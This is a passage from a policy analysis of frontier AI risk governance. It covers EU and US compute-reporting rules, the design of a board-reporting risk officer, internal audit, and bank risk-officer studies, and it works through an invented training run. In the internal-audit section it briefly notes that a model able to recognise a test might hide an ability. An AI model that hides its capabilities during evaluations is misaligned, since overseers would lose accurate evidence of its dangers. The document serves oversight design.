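The duty to document computation applies more widely than the duty to notify. It covers general-purpose models, and the European Commission treats 10²³ FLOP as the usual sign that a model is general-purpose. Under Annex XI of the Act, a provider's technical documentation must include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. On the form that accompanies the EU's Code of Practice, providers also describe how they measured the computation.

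A provider would satisfy these rules by reporting one figure for the whole model, but would struggle to defend that figure without data on individual runs, especially if the total includes reinforcement learning and synthetic data from many separate jobs. The Act therefore gives companies a practical reason to keep a compute record, but does not prescribe its contents. A company could still leave an abandoned branch or a general research experiment unrecorded if it decided that the work did not contribute to a model.

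The Commission's full enforcement powers over these providers took effect in August 2026. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists these powers as information requests, model evaluations, orders to reduce risk, and fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. Article 91 lets the Commission request the required documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, which in principle could include the entries behind a declared total. Article 101 allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so a provider could be fined for omitting entries as well as for falsifying them.

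No request for a named developer's compute figures appears to be public. The Commission can make such requests confidentially, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that it has made none.

### Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice

The AI Act does not say who inside a company should answer for systemic risk. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, offers an answer to companies that choose to sign it. Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter asks them to define responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. It describes four kinds of responsibility:

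- Oversight belongs to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- Support and monitoring belong to at least one executive who does not also run those activities. The Code gives a chief risk officer as an example.
- Assurance, meaning an independent opinion on whether the arrangements are adequate, belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit or an outside assessor.

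A signatory that makes all these assignments, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met this part of the commitment. The scheme closely follows the three lines model, with a board committee above it. Of current European guidance, it comes closest to requiring a risk officer, because it separates the monitoring executive from research and product development. The title is optional, and a company may divide the work differently if that suits its structure.

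Commitment 8 also asks signatories to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing resources. An executive who monitors risk could cite the reference to information when asking for the compute record, though the Code does not list that record among the things the executive must receive.

According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while other providers have to show in other ways that they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign therefore still has to manage systemic risk, but it has more freedom to decide who does so.

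### Executive Order 14110 and what became of it

The United States briefly had a federal reporting rule based on training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training activities, how they protected model weights, and the results of adversarial safety tests.

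The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. The 50,000 chips in the invented run have a combined peak of 5 × 10¹⁹, so a cluster twice that size would be exactly at the threshold. Reports on clusters could have helped the government check for undeclared runs, because it would have known where a very large run could take place.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on runs and clusters, including those planned for the following six months. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department finalized the rule. The rule would not have produced a full compute record, because it covered training only above the threshold. On a literal reading, a company that split its work into several runs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations would have had no runs to report.

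### California, New York and Illinois

The 10²⁶ figure remains in state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses it to define a frontier model. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The statute doesn't specify whether repeated operations count, so it is unclear whether the law applies to a model like the hypothetical one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just below the threshold.

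A large developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year and describe the internal governance practices that ensure its staff follow it. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. These summaries matter because a model can cause harm inside a company before outsiders can buy access to it. The summaries do not have to include the amount of computation used internally.

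SB 53 does not create a risk officer role, but its whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel and share their disclosures at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the disclosure accuses of wrongdoing. These employees could therefore report a serious omission in a compute record to the board without going through the head of research, if the omission bears on the dangers the law covers.

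SB 53 can also make a company's promise to count its compute legally binding. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) explains that the law holds developers to their published commitments. A company whose framework ties new safety tests to growth in its development compute therefore needs reliable figures to comply. The law may encourage vague frameworks, because a company that promises tests only "when appropriate" doesn't need those figures.

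New York's RAISE Act was stricter about responsibility when legislators passed it in June 2025, requiring developers to designate senior personnel to ensure compliance. Amendments in 2026 replaced much of the text with wording modelled on SB 53, including its broader language on internal governance. RAISE still differs from SB 53, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and lacks the whistleblower protections common elsewhere.

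Illinois followed later in 2026 with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it alongside the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of those duties by itself requires a log of individual runs or a risk officer.

SB 53 does not require developers to get an outside audit, and neither do California's newer audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

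### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on July 23, 2026. The bill again sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A Commerce Department official could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, even if better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous.

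The bill places developers in three tiers. Any company that trains a model above the threshold must report incidents and publish information about the models it releases. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that these basic duties start on the day a developer crosses the threshold, however small its revenue. A company would need a running total of its training compute to know which day that is.

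Further duties apply to a "large" developer, meaning one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. It must publish a safety framework, describe its internal governance and send the Commerce Department summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must also hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it follows its framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development, must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months.

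The audit clause is the closest the bill comes to requiring a risk officer. The auditor must assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for implementation" of the framework. A risk officer would fit that description, but so would a head of research with a large stake in the launch date, since the bill does not require independence from product work. The auditor would at least have to judge the person's actual authority, not just their job title.

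The bill is weaker on computation. It lists eleven kinds of information for the report accompanying a new model, but the total computation used in training isn't one of them. Auditors and verification organisations would have a right to the records they reasonably need, so they could ask for a compute record if a company keeps one, but the bill doesn't require the company to create one.

The bill's text may soon change. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also add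 disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill.

A rival proposal, H.R. 9917, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At the price Heim and Koessler assumed for 2024, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same sum buys more compute as chips improve, so a fixed dollar threshold would gradually exempt larger runs. No federal statute currently requires a compute record or a risk officer, and the White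 House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary.

### California's November proposals

California may act sooner. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory verification and on embedded auditors, independent monitors who work inside the companies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state's Government Operations Agency produced the resulting document, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which is not binding. Under its recommendations, licensed verification organisations would continually assess developers, have enough access to their models to do this, and give the state their unredacted findings. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that verification would cover training as well as deployment.

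Continual access during training would greatly change compute accounting. An auditor who arrives once a year has to reconstruct past runs from logs that the company has had months to edit. A monitor inside the company could compare each new entry with the chips in use, though only at sites the monitor could see. The monitor's independence would depend partly on who pays. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR employee who told state senators that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The article suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies rather than let companies choose them.

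CalMatters also lists a proposal that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. A developer would have to sort its computation by purpose, including inference by AI agents that write code or run experiments, because a total for each model would not show this use. Chan and colleagues expect this sorting to be the hard part of such a measure. The state could learn from a single yearly figure whether automation was growing, but an auditor would need job-level entries to check how the company had decided which computation to count.

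The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design AI. They came out the same week that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has drafted legislation and wants lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office. Lawmakers return to Sacramento on December 7. Moses notes that a new California law usually takes effect the following January unless it includes an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote.

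### From duties to compliance

A statute is good evidence of what a company must do and what penalty it risks, but it cannot show whether the company complied. ARI, an advocacy group that wants a stronger federal law, argues that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, takes a more favourable view in *Trust but Verify* (2026), its November review of how California is putting the law into practice. The review argues that regulators know too little to write detailed rules, so the law should first produce evidence. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, while public bodies check the claims. The review still concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and must ensure that the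 government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, which gives them useful knowledge of the subject but also a possible interest in how California applies the law.

According to the review, California is still deciding which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. These choices will affect what the state can learn about computation. Officials need to know whether a company's largest model exceeds 10²⁶ operations to decide whether SB 53 covers it, but the law doesn't require companies to report that number routinely. Officials therefore couldn't distinguish a company that counts narrowly and stays silent from one whose models are smaller.

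## How a risk officer who reports to the board would work

No law yet requires a frontier AI company to appoint a risk officer, so a company that wants one has to design the job itself. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) offers a starting point from older high-risk industries. It describes a senior executive who is responsible for how the company identifies, measures and reports risk, but does not decide which risks to take. It argues that without such an executive, senior managers tend to put deadlines and performance targets ahead of safety.

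*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) turned that description into criteria for scoring companies' published policies and found that most of the policies do not mention such an officer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gives equal weight to the officer and five other components: a committee that advises management on risk, a system for tracking risks, people who can challenge managers, regular risk reports to senior management and the board, and a central risk unit. One company scored 53 per cent overall but zero for the officer, while another scored 35 per cent overall but 75 per cent for the officer. The scores reflect what companies write down, but they suggest that appointing a risk officer adds little without staff, information and a route to the board.

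### Mandate, staff and access

The officer's mandate should list specific duties. The officer would review the compute budget of every large training run before launch, compare actual use with that budget, confirm that the tests in the safety framework took place, and report any gap to the board risk committee. The officer would also track risks that a FLOP count doesn't capture, such as theft of model weights or misuse of a model already on sale.

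A risk officer can't do this job alone. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends a central risk function, which would track risks, challenge managers' reasoning and prepare information for the board. At a frontier company, this unit would need people who can read training logs and rerun tests for dangerous capabilities. Otherwise it would have to accept the engineers' account of what the logs and tests show.

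The risk officer would also need dedicated chips, because a head of research who controls all the company's chips could postpone an awkward test indefinitely. The tests need relatively little compute. The hypothetical model from the earlier examples has 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters, so producing 10 billion tokens of test answers takes about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly more than 0.01 per cent of its pre-training compute.

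The officer should see the compute record, the job scheduler's logs and the raw test results as soon as the research managers do. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* warns that people at each level of a company have reasons to pass good news upwards, so senior managers may receive only a small fraction of the information relevant to risk. An officer who relies on summaries would have the same problem. The officer's access doesn't have to include the model weights, and leaving them out avoids giving thieves another target.

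### Appointment, pay and dismissal

There is much less writing on who should choose the officer at an AI company. *Corporate Governance for Frontier AI Labs*, a research agenda on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists defining senior management and board roles among the subjects that need more work. The rules for internal audit are better settled. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, auditors keep their independence through a direct line to the board, separation from product and safety teams, and insulation from incentives tied to developing or releasing models.

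A risk officer works more closely with management than an auditor does, so the company would have to adapt those rules. The chief executive could propose candidates and the risk committee could appoint one, because a chief executive who had no part in the choice might ignore the officer, and one who chose alone might pick someone unlikely to disagree. Only the committee should be able to dismiss the officer, and it should first hear the officer's side in private and record its reasons in the minutes.

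The committee should also set the officer's pay, with no bonus for revenue or release dates. Company shares can create a conflict of interest, because a successful launch raises their value. Paying entirely in cash removes that conflict, but the company may then struggle to hire somebody its researchers respect. Shares that the officer cannot sell for several years are a compromise. The officer would still gain from growth, but would also lose money if a hurried release later caused an accident.

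The officer should spend part of every ordinary meeting with the committee and no other executives in the room. If these private sessions are routine, holding one doesn't suggest that anything is wrong. An officer who has to request one reveals that there is a dispute, and may not request one over a small worry.

These protections depend on the board's ability to enforce them. Founders with voting control can usually replace directors, and even a board with full legal authority may not prevail. Schuett cites OpenAI, where in 2023 directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who they reportedly felt had withheld important information. The directors then had to resign after internal criticism and a public outcry. Schuett cautions that many details are not public and that nobody can tell whether better internal reporting would have changed the outcome. Still, the episode shows that a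 committee's formal right to protect a risk officer may have little effect if the staff and the public side with management.

### Three reporting lines

An officer who reports only to the chief executive attends the meetings where managers plan runs and releases, and can often get a problem fixed before it becomes a dispute. The chief executive can also order an immediate stop. But the chief executive usually makes the most serious risk decisions at a frontier company, so the officer would be assessing the person who sets their pay, and that person could edit what reaches the board.

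Reporting only to the board solves this problem but makes it harder for the officer to stay informed. Part-time directors cannot tell the officer what is happening inside the company from day to day, and engineers may treat the officer as an inspector and say as little as possible. The officer would then hear about a run after launch, when changing it costs more. The post would also come to resemble internal audit.

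A third arrangement combines the two. The officer reports to the chief executive on daily work and to the risk committee on the level of risk. The committee controls the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal. This keeps the officer close to decisions without letting one executive control what the directors hear. Its weakness is that the split in authority is ambiguous, so the chief executive may declare a matter settled before the committee learns of it, or the officer may keep quiet about one issue to preserve influence over another.

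A written list of matters that must go to the committee would limit this bargaining. It might include any overdue capability test, any run that exceeds its budget by more than 10 per cent, and any recommendation from the officer that management rejects. With such a list, the combined reporting line suits frontier companies best, because a run can start and finish between two quarterly board meetings and the officer has to learn of problems early.

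### A power to delay

The same timing makes it unwise to limit the officer to escalating concerns. The invented model's pre-training lasted 35 days. If the officer could only put a concern on the agenda for the next board meeting, the run might end before the directors discussed it, and the officer would be responsible for a risk without having any power over it.

A permanent veto would make the officer an owner of the company's risk decisions, a role that *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* says the officer should avoid. The head of research could argue that anything the officer had not vetoed must be safe. After approving a run, the officer would also have a reason to defend that approval if later tests went badly.

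The officer could instead have the power to stop the next step for up to seven days after any of a defined set of events, such as an overdue test or a budget overrun. This hold would lapse unless the committee extended it, so the committee would have to be able to meet by telephone within that time. Urgent security fixes should be exempt, because delaying one could increase the danger. The company should publish whatever rule it chooses. Stelling and colleagues found that current safety frameworks often don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

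Researchers may object that one cautious person could stall the company week after week. The committee can check for this by reviewing every hold afterwards, including how much it set back the company's work and whether the concern proved justified. It can then replace an officer who uses the power badly.

### Posts that the officer should not also hold

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) points out that it is often unclear whether researchers, engineers or a governance team should manage AI risk. He argues that the three lines model can help a company find and close gaps in coverage. It also shows which roles conflict.

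| Post | Main duty | Conflict if the risk officer also held it |
|---|---|---|
| Head of safety research | Develops tests and safeguards | The officer would judge the quality of their own team's work |
| Compliance officer | Makes sure the company obeys the law and keeps its published commitments | The officer might treat a lawful risk as an acceptable one |
| Head of internal audit | Tests whether controls work, including the risk officer's | The officer would tell the board how far to trust their own reports |

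The risk officer should not be the head of safety research, although a company will be most tempted to choose that person, who probably knows more about the models' dangers than any other executive. The head of safety research manages the team that writes the capability tests and builds the safeguards, and would have to admit the team's failure whenever a safeguard failed. Safety researchers may also need large new models to study, which gives them an interest in training runs going ahead. The officer should rely heavily on their advice without managing them.

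Compliance and risk overlap, but a model's legal requirements can differ from the danger it poses. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls just below the threshold in California's SB 53 and could still be the most dangerous model the company has built. Another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take it over the threshold and add paperwork, while changing almost nothing about what it can do. A small company that has to combine two posts would do least harm by combining compliance and risk, because both belong to the second line.

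Combining the risk officer with the head of internal audit would do the most harm, because the board would lose its only internal check on the officer's reports. Staff who move between risk management and internal audit can create a milder conflict of interest if they audit their own earlier work, so *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* recommends a cooling-off period before staff from technical or safety teams audit controls they helped design.

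### A run that outgrows its budget

Suppose the invented company's risk committee has approved 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning for its new model. The run uses 50,000 chips at an average utilisation of 20 per cent, which gives about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP a day, so the budget will last 35 days. The company's safety framework requires new capability tests before a model's development count grows by more than 50 per cent. The company last ran these tests when the count was 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after pre-training and synthetic data. The approved run would raise the count by 46 per cent, just under the limit.

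After 25 days the model is improving quickly, and the head of research asks to extend the run to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The scheduler compares the request with the approved budget, withholds the extra chip time and alerts the risk officer. Training continues, because the run has used only 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has almost ten days left in its budget. If the alert came only when the budget ran out, the company would have to either stop the run or skip the review.

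The officer's staff check the figures against the training log and finish their assessment two days later. The extension would raise the development count to 1.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 77 per cent above its level at the last tests. The run would pass the 50 per cent limit after 3.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, late on the thirty-eighth day. A full set of tests takes ten days. The officer recommends saving a checkpoint at once and testing it while training continues, so that the results are ready before the run reaches the limit.

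The head of research disagrees and has some good arguments. About a quarter of the compute in this kind of reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, which does not itself change the weights. The weekly quick tests show no new dangerous abilities. The full tests would take the company's best evaluators away from another model. If the results came late, 50,000 idle chips would cost $2.4 million a day, assuming $2 per chip-hour. The chief executive sides with the head of research and proposes a single set of tests at the end.

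The officer replies that the growth would still exceed 60 per cent if all generated text, including the synthetic data, were left out. The quick tests cover hacking but not biology. Because management has rejected a recommendation, the matter goes to the committee, and the officer puts the extension on hold until the directors can meet.

The three directors meet on the thirty-first day. They hear the officer alone, then the head of research, and then question both together. They have to decide whether anyone has given a good enough reason for the company to break a rule it published. That doesn't require them to judge whether the model is likely to have gained a dangerous ability, which none of them can do. Two directors vote to approve the extension on condition that full tests begin the next day and that training stops at the limit if the results are not in. The third votes against it because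 she wants the results before any extension.

Training stops on the thirty-eighth day and resumes a little over four days later, when the tests show that the model is better at finding software flaws but remains below the framework's danger level. If the chips stood idle, the pause cost about $10 million. Management could have avoided the pause by starting the tests when the officer first recommended them instead of arguing, because the tests would then have finished before the run reached the limit.

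A written record of this decision should include the original request, the figures on the day of the alert, the officer's assessment, management's reasons for rejecting it, the votes, the dissenting director's reasons and the condition. The company secretary should file it before the test results arrive, because people may misremember what they expected once they know the results. The file should also include the scheduler's log of the stop and restart, so that someone who did not attend the meeting can check whether the engineers obeyed the condition. The compliance officer would add a separate note because the extended run took the model past the California threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

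### The quarterly report

The committee can follow most of what the officer knows without a special meeting, through a short quarterly report that gives the same few indicators each time. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* separates key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for danger, from key control indicators, which measure how well safeguards work. The company pairs them in advance, so that if a risk indicator reaches a certain level, a control indicator must meet a matching standard. The table gives the invented company's report for the quarter of the extended run.

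| Indicator | This quarter | Level for action |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the newest model's development count since its last full tests | 24 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Runs that exceeded their original compute budget by more than 10 per cent | 1 | 1 |
| Computation at company sites that matches no entry in the compute record | 6 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Overdue capability tests | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful requests that got past safeguards in adversarial tests | 0.6 per cent | 1 per cent |
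| Incidents that took more than 72 hours to reach the officer | 1 of 7 | 1 |

If the growth figure reaches 50 per cent, the company must complete all overdue tests before training continues. The report should also list every recommendation that management rejected during the quarter, every hold, and any change in how the company calculates an indicator. If the report left out changes in calculation, a manager could improve a figure by redefining it.

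Directors without technical knowledge can follow a table like this because the company sets the levels for action before it knows the results. They can see that 6 per cent is above 5 per cent and ask where the missing computation went. They are less able to judge whether 5 per cent was the right level, so the committee should have a budget for an outside technical adviser who does not depend on management for work. Even a good adviser could offer only rough guidance on some of the levels. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* concedes that current methods cannot rigorously show that meeting a control target keeps risk within an acceptable limit, so figures below their limits are weak evidence that a model is safe.

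Much can also change between quarterly reports. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites estimates that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, or 40 to 50 per cent a quarter, and that major models appeared about every 110 days. The officer therefore has to report overruns and serious incidents as they happen and use the quarterly report to show trends.

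### Internal audit

The directors still have to decide how much to trust the report, because the officer chose the figures and most of the data came from the research teams. Schuett calls this a principal-agent problem, because the board is legally responsible for overseeing risks that its executives know far more about. He proposes internal audit as the remedy. In the invented company, the committee would ask the auditors to explain the 6 per cent of computation that matches no entry.

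Schuett expects internal audit to help a frontier company in several ways, and he gives most attention to finding ineffective risk controls. Capability tests are his main example. Developers may fail to test for an ability, or may run a laboratory test that reveals little about how the model behaves in real use. The researchers who build a model often test it too, so they may unintentionally play down a worrying result. Most tests examine only what a model does, not why, so a model that could recognise a test might hide an ability. Auditors could question how the company chose its tests, attend the meetings where staff discuss the results, and try to predict later results from earlier ones.

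He also thinks auditors could detect box-ticking, in which staff follow the wording of a safety framework but ignore its purpose. A risk officer's department could do this as easily as a research team. Internal audit could also receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who believed colleagues had split one large run into several entries could tell the auditors without disclosing secrets to an outsider.

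*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes three kinds of audit, which examine the models themselves, the technical systems around them, or the way the company makes decisions. An audit of the models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive and goes out of date quickly. An audit of decision-making is cheap and stays valid longer, but it can miss technical failures. Equifax, the American credit agency, had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it left known software vulnerabilities unpatched. An audit of the compute record is mostly of the second kind, because it tests logs and access controls. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills it requires.

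The company also has to decide who does the audit work. Its own auditors know its systems and can handle secrets safely, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may want to sell the company other services, and giving it sensitive material creates a security risk. According to the paper, an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists offers the most flexibility. A company can change the mix over time, as the British bank Monzo did between 2018 and 2024, when it moved from a fully outsourced audit function to a largely internal one.

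Access determines how much the auditors can conclude. Under professional standards, reasonable assurance requires enough evidence to support a firm opinion, while limited assurance requires less. Auditors who see only a policy on compute logging can say that the policy exists and seems sensible, but they need the scheduler's logs and the chip data to say that it works. The paper suggests giving general auditors access to governance documents and letting technical specialists inspect the most sensitive material in a clean room, a closed computer environment from which they cannot copy anything.

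Suppose the invented company's auditors get that access and trace most of the unmatched computation to a rented cluster whose logs the provider deleted after 30 days. They would report the finding and its effect, recommend keeping such logs for a year, and include management's reply, the person responsible and a deadline. The auditors could confirm that the log entries were missing but not what the chips had done, so the committee would have to treat that part of the compute record as unverified.

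Internal audit is slow compared with the work it examines. The paper describes annual reviews as the usual practice for high-risk areas, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. The hypothetical reinforcement learning run needs about eight weeks of training time, so a rapid review that began at launch might not finish until the run did. Continuous auditing, in which software checks the logs automatically, is faster but needs substantial investment and its own supervision. A company needs a risk officer as well as internal audit because audit can show that the officer missed overruns last year but is badly placed to catch the next one in time.

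Schuett accepts that audit would slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods and delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such delays can serve a company's own interests, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak because an ordinary product review could have caught a factual error in a demonstration, and the loss is little evidence of the value of auditing dangerous capabilities. The better argument for accepting delay is that some harms from a frontier model would fall on people outside the company, who have no say in its schedule.

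Management can capture internal audit as well as a risk officer. Schuett observes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, and he recommends external auditors as a complement. But if the risk officer, the internal auditors and several outside evaluators send the board separate reports that use different terms, directors can tire of reading them and still miss an area that nobody covered. Schuett suggests that these groups share definitions and, where possible, submit one integrated report.

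The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest limit to remove. Auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance. When Schuett revised his article in 2024, few candidates knew both auditing and frontier AI, and there was no established method for auditing frontier developers. He proposes training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Until enough people have both skills, a company's audit department could be correctly placed in the organisation but unable to recognise a misleading capability test.

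A company could also create either post mainly for appearances. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* allows this by asking companies to specify their oversight mechanisms only "as appropriate". *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* suggests that auditors look for recorded cases in which the safety framework stopped or materially changed a decision, and for releases that went ahead despite unresolved concerns or dissent in the minutes. The invented company could show them records of its four-day pause and the dissenting director's vote. If another company's minutes showed no holds, rejected recommendations or dissent over two years, its officer might be settling problems early or might have no influence. To find out, the auditors would have to interview engineers and compare the minutes with concerns that staff had raised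 elsewhere.

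## Studies of banks and nuclear safeguards

Economists who study banks have had to distinguish risk officers who have influence from those who don't, and their work comes closest to measuring what risk officers achieve. The closest precedent for compute accounting is nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors compare a plant's records with the material it holds.

### The rule for large American banks

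US banking law already requires the combined reporting line described in the previous section. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a bank holding company (a company that owns one or more banks) with at least $100 billion in assets must have a chief risk officer who reports "directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer". The same requirement applies to bank holding companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. According to the eCFR, the government's continually updated version of the Code, it also applies to large savings and loan holding companies.

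The officer oversees the company's risk limits, monitors and tests its controls, and reports deficiencies and emerging risks to the committee. The officer must also resolve deficiencies promptly, whereas the AI proposals would give the officer less responsibility for fixing problems. Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025), a legal guide, adds that the officer needs experience of managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk. The governance requirements do not specify who may dismiss the officer.

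The US Federal Reserve first issued the rule in 2014. The two main studies of bank risk officers use data from 2010 or earlier, so neither tests the rule.

### Stronger risk management and smaller losses

The larger body of data comes from Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013. They read the annual filings of 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of US banking assets in 2007, and gave each bank a yearly score from 1994 to 2009. Four of the score's six components describe the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two describe the board committee: whether any independent member had a background in finance, and whether the committee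 met more often than average. They weighted the components using a statistical technique based on how the six vary together.

The main outcome is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year (about 13 days). Tail risk averaged 4.7 per cent across the sample. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation in the sample) had 5.4 per cent lower tail risk the next year. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with itself over time, tail risk was 13.2 per cent lower. These modest but useful differences correspond to an average fall of about 4.4 or 4.1 per cent on a bad day, instead of 4.7 per cent.

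They also looked at the financial crisis. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.6 per cent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. They advise great caution about the size of these effects, because the crisis comparison cannot control for lasting differences between banks.

Having a risk officer cannot explain why some banks did better, because every bank in the sample had one by 2008, the worst year of the crisis, up from 40 per cent in 1994. The officer's standing and the committee's quality are harder to separate. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a better committee, while higher profits were associated with a better-paid officer. When each bank was compared only with itself over time, neither the officer's standing nor the committee's quality had a statistically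 significant link with tail risk. The study therefore gives more support to the whole arrangement than to the officer alone.

The study also does not establish how the arrangement works. High-scoring banks initially appeared to hold fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the calculation accounted for the largest banks holding a disproportionate share of them.

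### Officers who report to the board

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines risk officers' reporting lines. It compares governance data for 372 US banks in 2006 with shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Only 85 banks, mostly large ones, disclosed enough to show whom the risk officer reported to. The average bank among these 85 lost 26 per cent of its share value.

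After adjusting for size, capital and other factors, banks whose risk officer reported to the board did 24 percentage points better than banks where no risk officer reported to either the board or the chief executive. Banks whose officer reported to the chief executive did 28 points worse. The pattern was the same for return on equity, a measure of profit.

These large differences depend on very few banks. Seven officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have produced much of the result. The gap between the two groups is 52 points, twice the average loss, and the reporting line is unlikely to have caused all of it. The study also has no separate category for officers who report to both, as US law now requires. Aebi and colleagues prefer a different arrangement, in which the risk officer and the chief executive rank equally and both report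 to the board.

Some of the study's other results give less support to formal structures. A risk officer's seat on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. Banks with a dedicated risk committee had returns 31 points lower, other things being equal, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with an improvement of about 5 points. By these estimates, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to make up the difference, while the average committee met about four times. This suggests that quarterly meetings may be too few for a frontier AI company's risk committee, although the estimates again come from a small sample.

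Aebi and colleagues add that strong risk governance may reduce a bank's returns in normal years. Before 2007, an officer who recognised the danger and cut risks would have made the bank look worse than its competitors.

### Careful banks and strong officers

Suppose a bank's cautious directors lend carefully and also hire a powerful risk officer. Their bank loses less in a crisis than one run by aggressive directors, but it might have done so even if the officer had achieved nothing. The opposite bias is also possible, because a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong officer to manage them, and the officer will then look less useful than they are.

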